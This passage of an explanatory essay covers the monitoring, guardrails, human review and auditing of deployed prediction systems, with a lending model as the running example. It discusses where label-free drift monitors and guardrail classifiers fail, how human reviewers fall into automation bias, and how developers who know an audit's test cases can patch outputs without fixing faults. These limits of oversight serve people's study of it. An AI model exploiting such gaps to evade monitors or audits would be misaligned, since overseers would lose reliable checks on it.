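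More recent work confirms the limit without finding a way around it. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used 1.37 million LendingClub loans to test four monitors that ran without outcomes. When Solozobov changed the relationship between inputs and defaults but left the inputs alone, none of the monitors moved. This was inevitable because the monitors never used the altered outcomes, but it is a useful check for anyone who expects combining several monitors to cover the gap. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a related result for models that rank shares. If only the link between inputs and outcomes changes, no signal calculated from the model's scores alone can detect the change better than chance.

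Some methods instead compare the predictions of several models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models as a warning sign and reports good results on hospital data. Disagreement can reveal that new patients differ from those in the training data. But if patients look the same in the data and their illness has become more dangerous, models trained on the same old records will still agree, so this method would miss the change.

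An estimate made without outcomes can still be useful if the lender has independent reasons to believe the assumption behind it. It is reasonable to assume that the mix of applicants has changed more than their behaviour after an advertising campaign, but not after a sharp rise in unemployment. The lender should therefore report the assumption with the estimate, so that a reader of "estimated defaults: 290" knows that a recession would invalidate the figure.

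### Getting a few outcomes sooner

The impossibility result applies only to monitors that have no outcome data. When the full outcome takes a year, early signs of default can still help. Suppose 1.5% of borrowers, or about 128 out of 8,500, normally miss a payment in their first three months. If the odds of missing one double, the number rises to about 251, far more than chance would explain. The lender would learn of the problem nine months earlier than by waiting for defaults, before making another 76,500 loans.

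Using early missed payments to track accuracy relies on them continuing to predict default. They would stop doing so during a payment holiday, because even borrowers who were likely to default would have no payments to miss.

For some tasks, though not for predicting default, people can supply the correct answer straight away. Staff can read a payslip and check whether the software got the income right. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of such checks with a large number of automatic ones. Suppose a second program also reads the payslips and disagrees with the first on 2.0% of 10,000. Staff check 300 of them by hand and find that the first program misread 3.0%, whereas the second program disagreed with it on only 2.3% of the same 300. The second program therefore misses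 some errors, and the lender corrects for this:

estimated error rate = 2.0% + (3.0% − 2.3%) = 2.7%

The second program doesn't have to be accurate, because the hand checks correct its average error. If it is accurate, the estimate varies less than one based on hand checks alone. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the organisation chooses, whatever kind of change occurs. The guarantee holds only if staff check a fair sample of current cases, not just payslips that customers have complained about.

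The lender can get a more precise estimate from 300 checks by checking a larger share of the payslips the software is unsure about. Suppose the software is unsure about 1,000 payslips, of which 5% are wrong, and sure about the other 9,000, of which 0.1% are wrong. If staff check 150 from each group and weight the results by group size, the estimate is as precise as one from nearly 700 payslips chosen at random. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines this grouping with a higher chance of selecting the most informative cases within each group. The gain can shrink if the software's confidence is a poor guide to where its errors are.

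### When the lender sees only the people it approved

If the lender becomes more cautious and refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants, it never learns which refusals were mistakes. A model that wrongly refuses a whole group of good borrowers can therefore have an excellent record on the loans the lender makes.

This is the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) sets out conditions under which recorded outcomes can stand in for missing ones. First, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, whether the lender sees the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome would be. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. The lender's 10% threshold breaks the second condition because applicants above it have no chance of approval.

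To fix this, the lender could approve a few of the refused applicants at random. Suppose it approves 60 of the 3,000 and 15 of them default, which is a quarter. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) = 0.11

The default rate among all refused applicants is therefore probably between 14% and 36%. That range is above the lender's 10% threshold, so its refusals make sense on average.

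The average could still hide a mistake. The replacement model tested earlier greatly overestimated the risk of applicants with short credit histories. If such applicants make up a fifth of those refused, only about 12 of the 60 loans go to them. Even if none of the 12 defaulted, the true default rate could be as high as 22%. After a year of random approvals, there would be 144 such loans. If seven of those borrowers defaulted, the true rate would plausibly be between about 2% and 10%, and the lender would have good reason to stop refusing similar applicants. But it would have to wait another year for the last of those outcomes.

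Random approvals can be combined with importance weighting to correct for both missing outcomes and changes in the population. An applicant with a 2% chance of random approval counts 50 times (1/0.02), to represent 49 similar applicants who were refused. If such applicants have since become twice as common, the weight is 100. Ulichney and Coston tested a more refined version of this calculation on hospital patient records. It tracked a model's true error better than methods that made only one of the two corrections.

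### What random approval costs, and whom it affects

The profit from nine good loans covers the loss from one default, so the 45 people who repay cover five of the 15 defaults. If each default costs $6,000, the other ten cost $60,000 a month, or $1,000 for each of the 60 random loans. A bank that lends $70 million a month can afford this, but a small lender might not be able to.

The lender could reduce the cost by making most of its random approvals just above the threshold, where a wrong refusal is most likely and the expected loss is smallest. It would need to record each applicant's chance of approval and weight the outcomes accordingly. But it would learn much less about people with high scores, and the model may be making some of its worst mistakes on them.

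The borrowers have more at stake. Fifteen of them default and are left with damaged credit records and debts they might not otherwise have had. The lender could reduce the harm by waiving late fees or offering smaller loans. But people may be more likely to repay smaller loans, in which case the result would not apply to ordinary ones. The lender should also tell these borrowers that its model rated the loan as risky.

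The 2,940 people not chosen by the lottery are no worse off than they would be without it, although choosing this way may seem unfair to them. Without the lottery, the lender may go on refusing good borrowers for years. For loans of moderate size, the case for a small, open trial is fairly strong, since 45 more people a month would get loans and repay them.

The case for randomly overriding a model to observe outcomes is much weaker where a mistake could injure someone. A hospital could not reasonably send home a random sample of patients whom its model classifies as critically ill.

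Other sources of evidence are cheaper but less reliable. Staff sometimes override the model and approve high-scoring applicants, but presumably for reasons that the data don't record. If loan officers make the decisions and receive cases more or less at random, an analyst can compare strict officers with lenient ones. The extra loans that a lenient officer approves indicate how some of the applicants a strict officer refused would have turned out. This comparison isn't possible when a lender applies one fixed threshold to everyone.

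### When the decision changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 60. The records show that the other 30 deteriorated, so the model's precision appears to be 30% instead of 60%. A more effective treatment would lower the measured precision further. A validator who compared predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model exaggerates risk.

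A real decline in accuracy could also produce the same record. If only 40 of the flagged patients would have deteriorated and treatment saved a quarter of them, 30 would still deteriorate. The hospital can't distinguish these situations using only the predictions and outcomes.

In lending, a decision can make a prediction come true. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers with a predicted default risk of 8%, and the larger payments raise their default rate from 5% to 8%. The model then looks well calibrated, although the higher interest rate caused three of every eight defaults.

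Retraining on outcomes like these can do harm. Ulichney and Coston connect their work to this problem, known as performativity, in which actions based on a model's predictions change the data that later models learn from. Suppose the hospital sends an alert when predicted risk is at least 50%, treats patients only after an alert, and retrains the model each year on the latest year's records:

| Year | Predicted risk for these patients | Alert and treatment? | Deteriorate, out of 100 |
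|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | 30 |
| 2 | 30% | No | 60 |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 30 |

The model learns from the first year that these patients are fairly safe, although they were safe only because staff treated them. In the second year it sends no alerts, and 30 more patients deteriorate. The pattern would be less tidy in real hospitals, because staff also treat patients without being prompted and engineers usually train on several years of data. But the error would still tend to reduce alerts for the patients whom treatment helps most.

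To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment and when. It can then use the flagged patients who weren't treated to estimate what would have happened to the others without treatment. Suppose staff were too busy to treat 20 of the 100 flagged patients, and 12 of those 20 deteriorated. That gives a precision of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if the untreated patients were as ill as the rest. If staff skipped those who looked well, perhaps only six of the 20 would deteriorate, and the model would again appear to have a precision of 30%.

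Shadow running avoids some of these difficulties, because staff can't react to alerts they don't see. The results still show how patients fare under ordinary care, which includes some treatment, and they go out of date as patients and care change.

A randomised trial gives the clearest answer. If the hospital hides half of the 100 alerts at random, and staff treat only the patients whose alerts they see, about 30 of the 50 patients with hidden alerts will deteriorate, compared with 15 of the other 50. This measures both the model's precision and the benefit of acting on its alerts. But treatment would have prevented about 15 of the deteriorations in the hidden group, so the hospital can justify the trial only while it is uncertain whether the alerts help.

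## What can stop a wrong output before it reaches a person?

Accuracy estimates describe a model's decisions on average and are often available only after the letters have gone out. To stop a particular wrong letter, the lender needs a control between the model and the applicant. Guardrails check one output at a time, while limits and stop switches act on the whole system. Many of these controls refer the case to a member of staff, so they depend on how well that person can spot a mistake.

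### Fixed rules and guardrail classifiers

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule. The lender's software can hold any loan above the lender's maximum, any predicted probability outside 0 to 1, and any refusal letter to an applicant whose predicted risk is below 10%. These rules rarely raise a false alarm, because they flag only things that should never happen. They can't catch a wrong prediction that breaks no rule, such as 7% when it should have been 14%.

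For errors that no rule describes, the lender can use a guardrail classifier, a second model that scores each output for signs of trouble. Suppose a language model drafts the lender's letters and 1 letter in 1,000 contains a false statement. The classifier (which may itself be a language model) flags 95% of the bad letters and 2% of the good ones. Over 100,000 letters, the results are:

| | Bad letters | Good letters | Total |
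|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are correct. Good letters outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on the good letters produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, expresses this through the likelihood ratio (LR), the rate at which a classifier flags bad cases divided by the rate at which it flags good ones. If π is the share of cases that are bad, then:

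share of alarms that are right = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × 1/LR)

The lender's classifier catches 95% of bad letters and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. For half its alarms to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. If it still caught 95% of bad letters, it could flag only about one good letter in 1,050.

Pollanen studies the tools that US courts use to predict whether defendants awaiting trial will be arrested for a violent felony. If 3% of defendants are arrested for one, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for a "high risk" flag to be right half the time. Published evidence suggests that current tools reach 2 to 6. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help because it leaves defendants ranked in the same order.

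Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more real cases. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean's surface. Only about 5% of the images contain one. At the original threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 96.3% of the waves in the images that staff had checked, but it also raised 26,472 false alarms, and only 19.2% of its alarms were right. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut false alarms to 6,193, but the classifier found only 81.8% of the waves. On those figures, missed waves rose from about 240 to about 1,190.

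The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged output. At 10,000 letters a month, the lender would get about 209 alarms, or ten each working day. If staff can check a letter in three minutes, they would spend about ten hours a month catching nine or ten bad letters, which seems well worth it. If the software instead blocks every flagged letter, about 200 applicants a month would get no decision because of a false alarm.

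The lender could also run a second classifier on the flagged letters. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 69% of the letters flagged by both would be bad, and the pair would still catch 90% of all bad letters. But classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Guardrails need monitoring too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines guardrails that keep a fixed threshold when engineers update the underlying model. It classes a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall by at least half. The lender's staff would notice the extra work if the false-positive rate doubled to 4%, but they might welcome a drop by half, even though the guardrail could also be missing more bad letters.

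### Abstention

A system can also abstain, leaving the cases it is least sure about to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it still decides by itself. Take the software that reads incomes from payslips. Suppose the lender ranks 10,000 payslips by the software's confidence and sends the least certain ones to staff:

| Payslips sent to staff | Coverage | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
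|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 59 | 0.59% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 5 | 0.07% |

Referring the first 1,000 cases to staff removes 50 errors from the automatic decisions, and referring the next 2,000 removes only four more. The lender would probably stop at 1,000. The last few errors come from payslips that the software misreads with high confidence, so abstention can't catch them without sending nearly everything to staff.

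Referral also delays decisions for applicants. If the software assigns lower confidence scores to handwritten payslips from small employers, people who work for those employers will wait longer. The lender should therefore check who gets referred as well as how many.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction and guarantees how often such ranges contain the true value. Suppose a program estimates applicants' annual incomes from their bank statements. Staff compare 99 of its estimates with tax records, using cases that played no part in fitting the program. If the 90th smallest error is 2,400, the program reports a new estimate of 36,000 as a range of 33,600 to 38,400.

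In general, with n checked cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the lender uses the error ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The guarantee is:

P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The lender can use the range to decide when the program should abstain. If the lender requires an income of at least 30,000, the program can accept the applicant above, whose whole range exceeds the minimum. An applicant with an estimated income of 31,000 has a range of 28,600 to 33,400, which is partly below the minimum, so the program refers that applicant to a member of staff.

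The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that they would be equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. This holds regardless of how the program works or how its errors are distributed.

Even then, the 90% is an average over all applicants, as *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) points out. If nine in ten applicants are salaried and the ranges are right for 93% of them, the ranges could be right for only 63% of the self-employed and still meet the guarantee.

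Drift breaks exchangeability. Suppose a bank redesigns its statements and the program's errors double. A new error is then more likely to rank among the largest. If 60% of the old errors were below 1,200, the ±2,400 range will contain the true income only about 60% of the time, but the program will still report it as a 90% range.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that for independent cases, the guarantee falls by at most twice the average total variation distance between the old cases and the new one. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.03, the lender's 90% guarantee would fall to no less than 84%. At 0.45 or more, no guarantee would remain. The lender can't calculate the distance from applications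 alone, because it also depends on how inputs relate to outcomes. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a similar limit for a related method, but starts from a guarantee of 80% where the standard method gives 90%.

When Barber and colleagues applied the standard method to Australian electricity data, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true value fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch. They kept it close to 90% by giving recent cases more weight. That works for electricity use, which is known almost at once. But for a lender predicting default, the most recent loans with known outcomes would already be a year old.

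The ranks can also reveal drift. If staff keep checking a sample of incomes and far more than 10% fall outside their ranges, the cases are no longer exchangeable. *WATCH* (2025) turns this idea into a monitoring method for deployed systems.

### Fallbacks, limits and stop switches

When the system is faulty, checking individual outputs may not be enough. The lender can switch to a fallback, such as a simpler model that uses only the bureau score, or have staff decide every case until engineers fix the fault. A rate limit caps how many actions the system can take in a given period. A stop switch halts the system, and a rollback restores an earlier version.

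The American stockbroker Knight Capital lacked most of these controls on 1 August 2012, when a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was an order router with fixed instructions, not a machine-learning model, but the missing controls would apply to either. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

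Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight Capital wrote new code for its order router to handle a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer had the counter that told it when an order was filled, so it kept sending orders. The router made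 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second.

Several controls could have prevented or limited the loss:

| Control | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Second check of a release | Knight did not require one, and nobody noticed the missed server |
| Alerts | The system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them |
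| Comparing outputs with inputs | Another part of the system recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information |
| Price limit | A 9.5% cap did not apply to these orders, because they arrived before the market opened |
| Exposure limit | The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders |
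| Stop procedure | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading |

Knight made the problem worse when it tried to roll back. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. A rollback has to restore everything the earlier version depended on. If the lender's new model takes monthly incomes and its old one took annual incomes, restoring the old model without the old feed would make every applicant's income look far too low.

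Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, that review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they "functioned as intended". It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An earlier accident, in which test data generated real price quotes, had cost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight responded with fixes specific to that accident. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

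Stopping a system is easier in some settings than in others. The lender can hold its letters for a day with little harm, so it could set tight limits and stop the system before anyone has found the cause of a problem. A hospital that switches off a model predicting deterioration needs another way to watch its patients, one that staff have already practised using.

### What a human reviewer needs

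European law treats human review as a central safeguard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice.

Reviewers need support as well as an override button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling them clearly that they may overrule the system, training them on cases with known errors, and showing them the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overruling the system should also not harm their careers, as it could if managers counted only how many cases they finish.

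Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. A loan officer who sees only "predicted risk: 12%" has nothing to check it against. At the child-protection agencies described in *Better Together?* (2025), the law requires workers to have evidence other than the algorithm's score before they investigate certain reports of maltreatment.

Reviewers also need time. At three minutes a case, reviewing all of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions would take 500 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. Green, a critic of human oversight policies, observes that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

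### How well people catch errors

People with relevant training still accept a good deal of wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

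When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). They did so in 23 of 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The groups are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the model's answer may have rated its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that citations or explanations added to make review more careful could instead make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong answer.

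A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the effect of wrong AI advice on diagnosis. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six cases, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of those cases. The second group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

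*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists in which the effect was larger. Researchers showed them mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Other studies find less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The medical trials show that experts can also have automation bias, but short tests with planted errors are a poor guide to how often reviewers miss real errors.

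People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the US public with the military academy at West Point. Automation bias was less common at West Point (3.9% against 9.0%), but algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to follow the AI, was about 45% in both groups. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, finds that judges often override algorithms too, and describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. The lender therefore can't learn much from the override rate alone. It would have to know whether the overrides were right, which it could test, for example, by planting known errors among the cases its staff review.

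When most alarms are false, wrong overrides can cancel out the benefit of review. Of the lender's 209 flagged letters a month, about 9.5 are bad and 200 are good. If staff correct 65% of the bad letters, they fix about six. But if they also spoil 3% of the good ones, they introduce six new errors, and the number of bad letters barely changes.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment for a lender. In 2023, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some received no AI advice. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. Participants followed both equally often, even though they knew which kind they had. The generic AI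 shifted their choices against women and Italians. Participants did not follow either AI closely, and they partly overrode the fair one to suit their own preferences. Afterwards, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

Good design can improve review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half of ChatGPT's answers contained planted errors. A reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus a traffic-light rating of each answer by three other language models, raised the physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra work.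 The lender should therefore expect too many approvals if approving a letter takes one click and changing it takes a written justification.

### Does requiring human review make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of on the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

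Human review can be useful without being perfect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats the aim of oversight as reducing risk, and a reviewer who catches two thirds of errors reduces it if they introduce few new ones. An AI assistant can also make reviewers more accurate. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which one side has not responded.

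These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they also support Green's demand for evidence. A lender can learn which errors its reviewers catch by testing them with planted ones. If it merely appoints reviewers, it won't know what they catch, and it may accept a worse model because it believes they will make up for the model's flaws.

The replies answer the objection that review legitimises a flawed system less well, because a reviewer usually checks whether a case was handled correctly under the existing rules. In interviews after the lending and hiring experiment, participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A loan officer with that attitude could correct every misread income without questioning the 10% threshold.

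Green would therefore move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and it could go ahead only with democratic approval.

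## What does an audit examine, and what can it conclude?

An audit usually covers months of past decisions, whereas guardrails and human reviewers act on each decision before it takes effect. An audit can therefore show whether the guardrails and reviewers made any difference. The auditor's criteria may come from a law, a standard or the organisation's own policy.

### Outputs, systems and controls

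An auditor can examine a system's outputs, the system itself with its code and data, or the organisation's controls. Each object calls for different evidence:

| Object | A question at the lender | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the lender refuse women more often than men? | Decisions and applicants' characteristics | Why the rates differ |
| System | Does the live code calculate income as the training code did? | Code, data and the model | Whether staff follow the model |
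| Controls | Did a validator approve the model, and did anyone fix the faults the validator found? | Policies, records and interviews | Whether the model is accurate |

A lender may have a poor model despite perfect validation files, or happen to have a good model without keeping any files. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audited" unless they know whether the auditor examined the files or the model itself.

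### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors work for the organisation and can usually see its code, records and staff. They can also act before a launch, when nobody has been harmed yet. But they share an interest with the people they audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, acknowledges this and warns that internal audits could become "acts of reputation management".

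A commissioned auditor comes from outside, but the client pays, negotiates the scope and often decides whether to publish the result.

Researchers and journalists can also audit a system without its owner's consent. Raji and colleagues cite a 2018 audit of facial analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies could not veto this finding, but outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, and only after it has started to affect people.

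### One audit from scope to remedy

Suppose the lender's internal auditors examine the 9,000 refusals it issued from January to June 2026.

Auditors begin by setting the scope, meaning the decisions, period and possible harms they will examine. Raji and colleagues proposed a framework with five stages: scoping, mapping the people and systems involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. Early on, the auditors list the ways a system could fail and rank them by likelihood and severity. Raji and colleagues try this on two imaginary products. A photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile might exclude autistic people, or people from cultures where smiling habits differ. A tool that screens reports of child abuse might miss a child who then dies, or lead to the separation of a family that could have recovered.

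The criteria define what counts as a failure. The lender's auditors use its written rule, which allows staff and software to refuse an applicant only if the predicted risk, based on correct inputs, is at least 10%. Fairness criteria are harder to write. If an auditor finds unequal error rates, the engineers will want to know how large a difference is acceptable. Raji and colleagues had no general answer, though they hoped the field could develop tolerances like those in safety engineering.

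The auditors then need access to the decision logs, the model and the applicants' documents. They draw 300 refusals at random and recalculate each score. Every score matches the log. They also compare the stored incomes with the payslips, and in six cases the income on the payslip is twelve times the stored figure. With the right income, all six applicants would have scored below 10%. Recalculation alone would have missed this, because it uses the same wrong incomes.

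Six errors in 300 is 2%, so the total number of errors among the 9,000 refusals is probably between about 70 and 390. All six date from one week in March, when the income supplier sent monthly figures. A useful finding includes the cause as well as the count, because the cause determines the remedy. The lender can rescore the approximately 350 people it refused that week, contact those it refused wrongly, and add the check on median income that would have caught the fault.

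For the photo booth, the hypothetical remedy is to retrain the detector on more varied faces and ask users for permission first. The child-abuse tool might not go ahead.

Someone also has to check later whether the remedy was carried out. In August 2026, New York's state comptroller reported that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on the city's own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

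### Records for reconstructing a past decision

An applicant whom the lender refused in March asks in November why it refused her. If staff simply run her application again, they may get 7% where the March score was 11%, and they won't know whether the model, the data or her finances changed. To reconstruct the decision, the lender needs these records:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they arrived, with dates | Her bureau score has changed since March |
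| Version of the code that prepared the inputs | A later version may treat a missing income differently |
| Version of the model | Engineers may have refitted it |
| Threshold, overlays and other rules in force | A risk of 11% means approval under a 12% threshold |
| Guardrail results and staff actions | A loan officer may have overridden the model |
| Final decision and letter | The letter may give the wrong reason |

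Version numbers help an auditor only if the lender also keeps the old models and code. An auditor can test the archive by picking past decisions at random and trying to reproduce them. The log should also be hard to edit, since the people under audit often run the system that stores it.

The EU AI Act's general six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short here. The applicant asked their question after eight months, and the lender needs twelve months to find out which borrowers defaulted.

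These records explain a decision but not how the model was designed. To document the design, Raji and colleagues borrow the design history file from the medical device industry. The file collects documents from a product's development, so an auditor can find out, for example, who chose twelve months as the period for default and what alternatives they considered.

### How access limits the conclusion

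Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access, of which these three matter most:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit inputs and see outputs | Test cases and trial-and-error searches for failures |
| White-box | The model's inner workings, and the ability to retrain it | More efficient searches for failures, and analysis of what produces an output |
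| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, details of use and internal test results | Tracing faults to the data or to design choices |

With black-box access, an auditor can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effect of the guardrail around it. If no false statement appears in 1,000 of the lender's letters, the language model may be reliable, or a filter may have blocked its mistakes. The difference matters if the lender later changes the filter. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

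How much this matters depends on the system. The lender's default model has four inputs, so an auditor could try 20 values of each, or 160,000 combinations, and map its behaviour almost completely. Nobody can do that for a large neural network that accepts any text or image. Even for the lender's model, queries would not show that developers fitted it only to approved borrowers, or whether the version tested was the one in use. To find that out, the auditor would have to see documents and talk to staff.

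While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for some questions, such as the refusal rate for women, which is easier to find in a system's decisions than in its code, but it fails when an auditor asks why refusal rates differ between groups. Companies also worry about leaks. To address this, Casper and colleagues suggest secure research sites, legal agreements, and software that lets auditors run tests on a model without copying it.

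Their more modest and more widely useful conclusion is that an audit report should disclose what access the auditor had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing this.

### What an assurance opinion means

In auditing, assurance is the confidence a reader can place in a conclusion because an independent person has tested it against criteria. Financial auditors distinguish two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and supports a positive statement, such as "the lender followed its refusal rule". Limited assurance takes less work and lets the auditor say only that they found no sign of a breach. The UK government uses "assurance" more broadly, to mean "ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

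Either kind of opinion depends on the criteria. In the audit of refusals, the true error rate could be as high as 4.3%, so the 300 files would support a favourable opinion if the lender tolerated errors in 5% of refusals, but not if it tolerated only 3%. Neither opinion would address whether 10% is the right threshold for refusing a loan.

### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city passed the measure, Local Law 144, in 2021. It took effect in January 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *DCWP AEDT FAQ*). Employers that use a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines range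 from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit measures outputs only. Its main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 men (50%) and 172 women (43%). The impact ratio for women is 0.43/0.50 = 0.86. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires auditors to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

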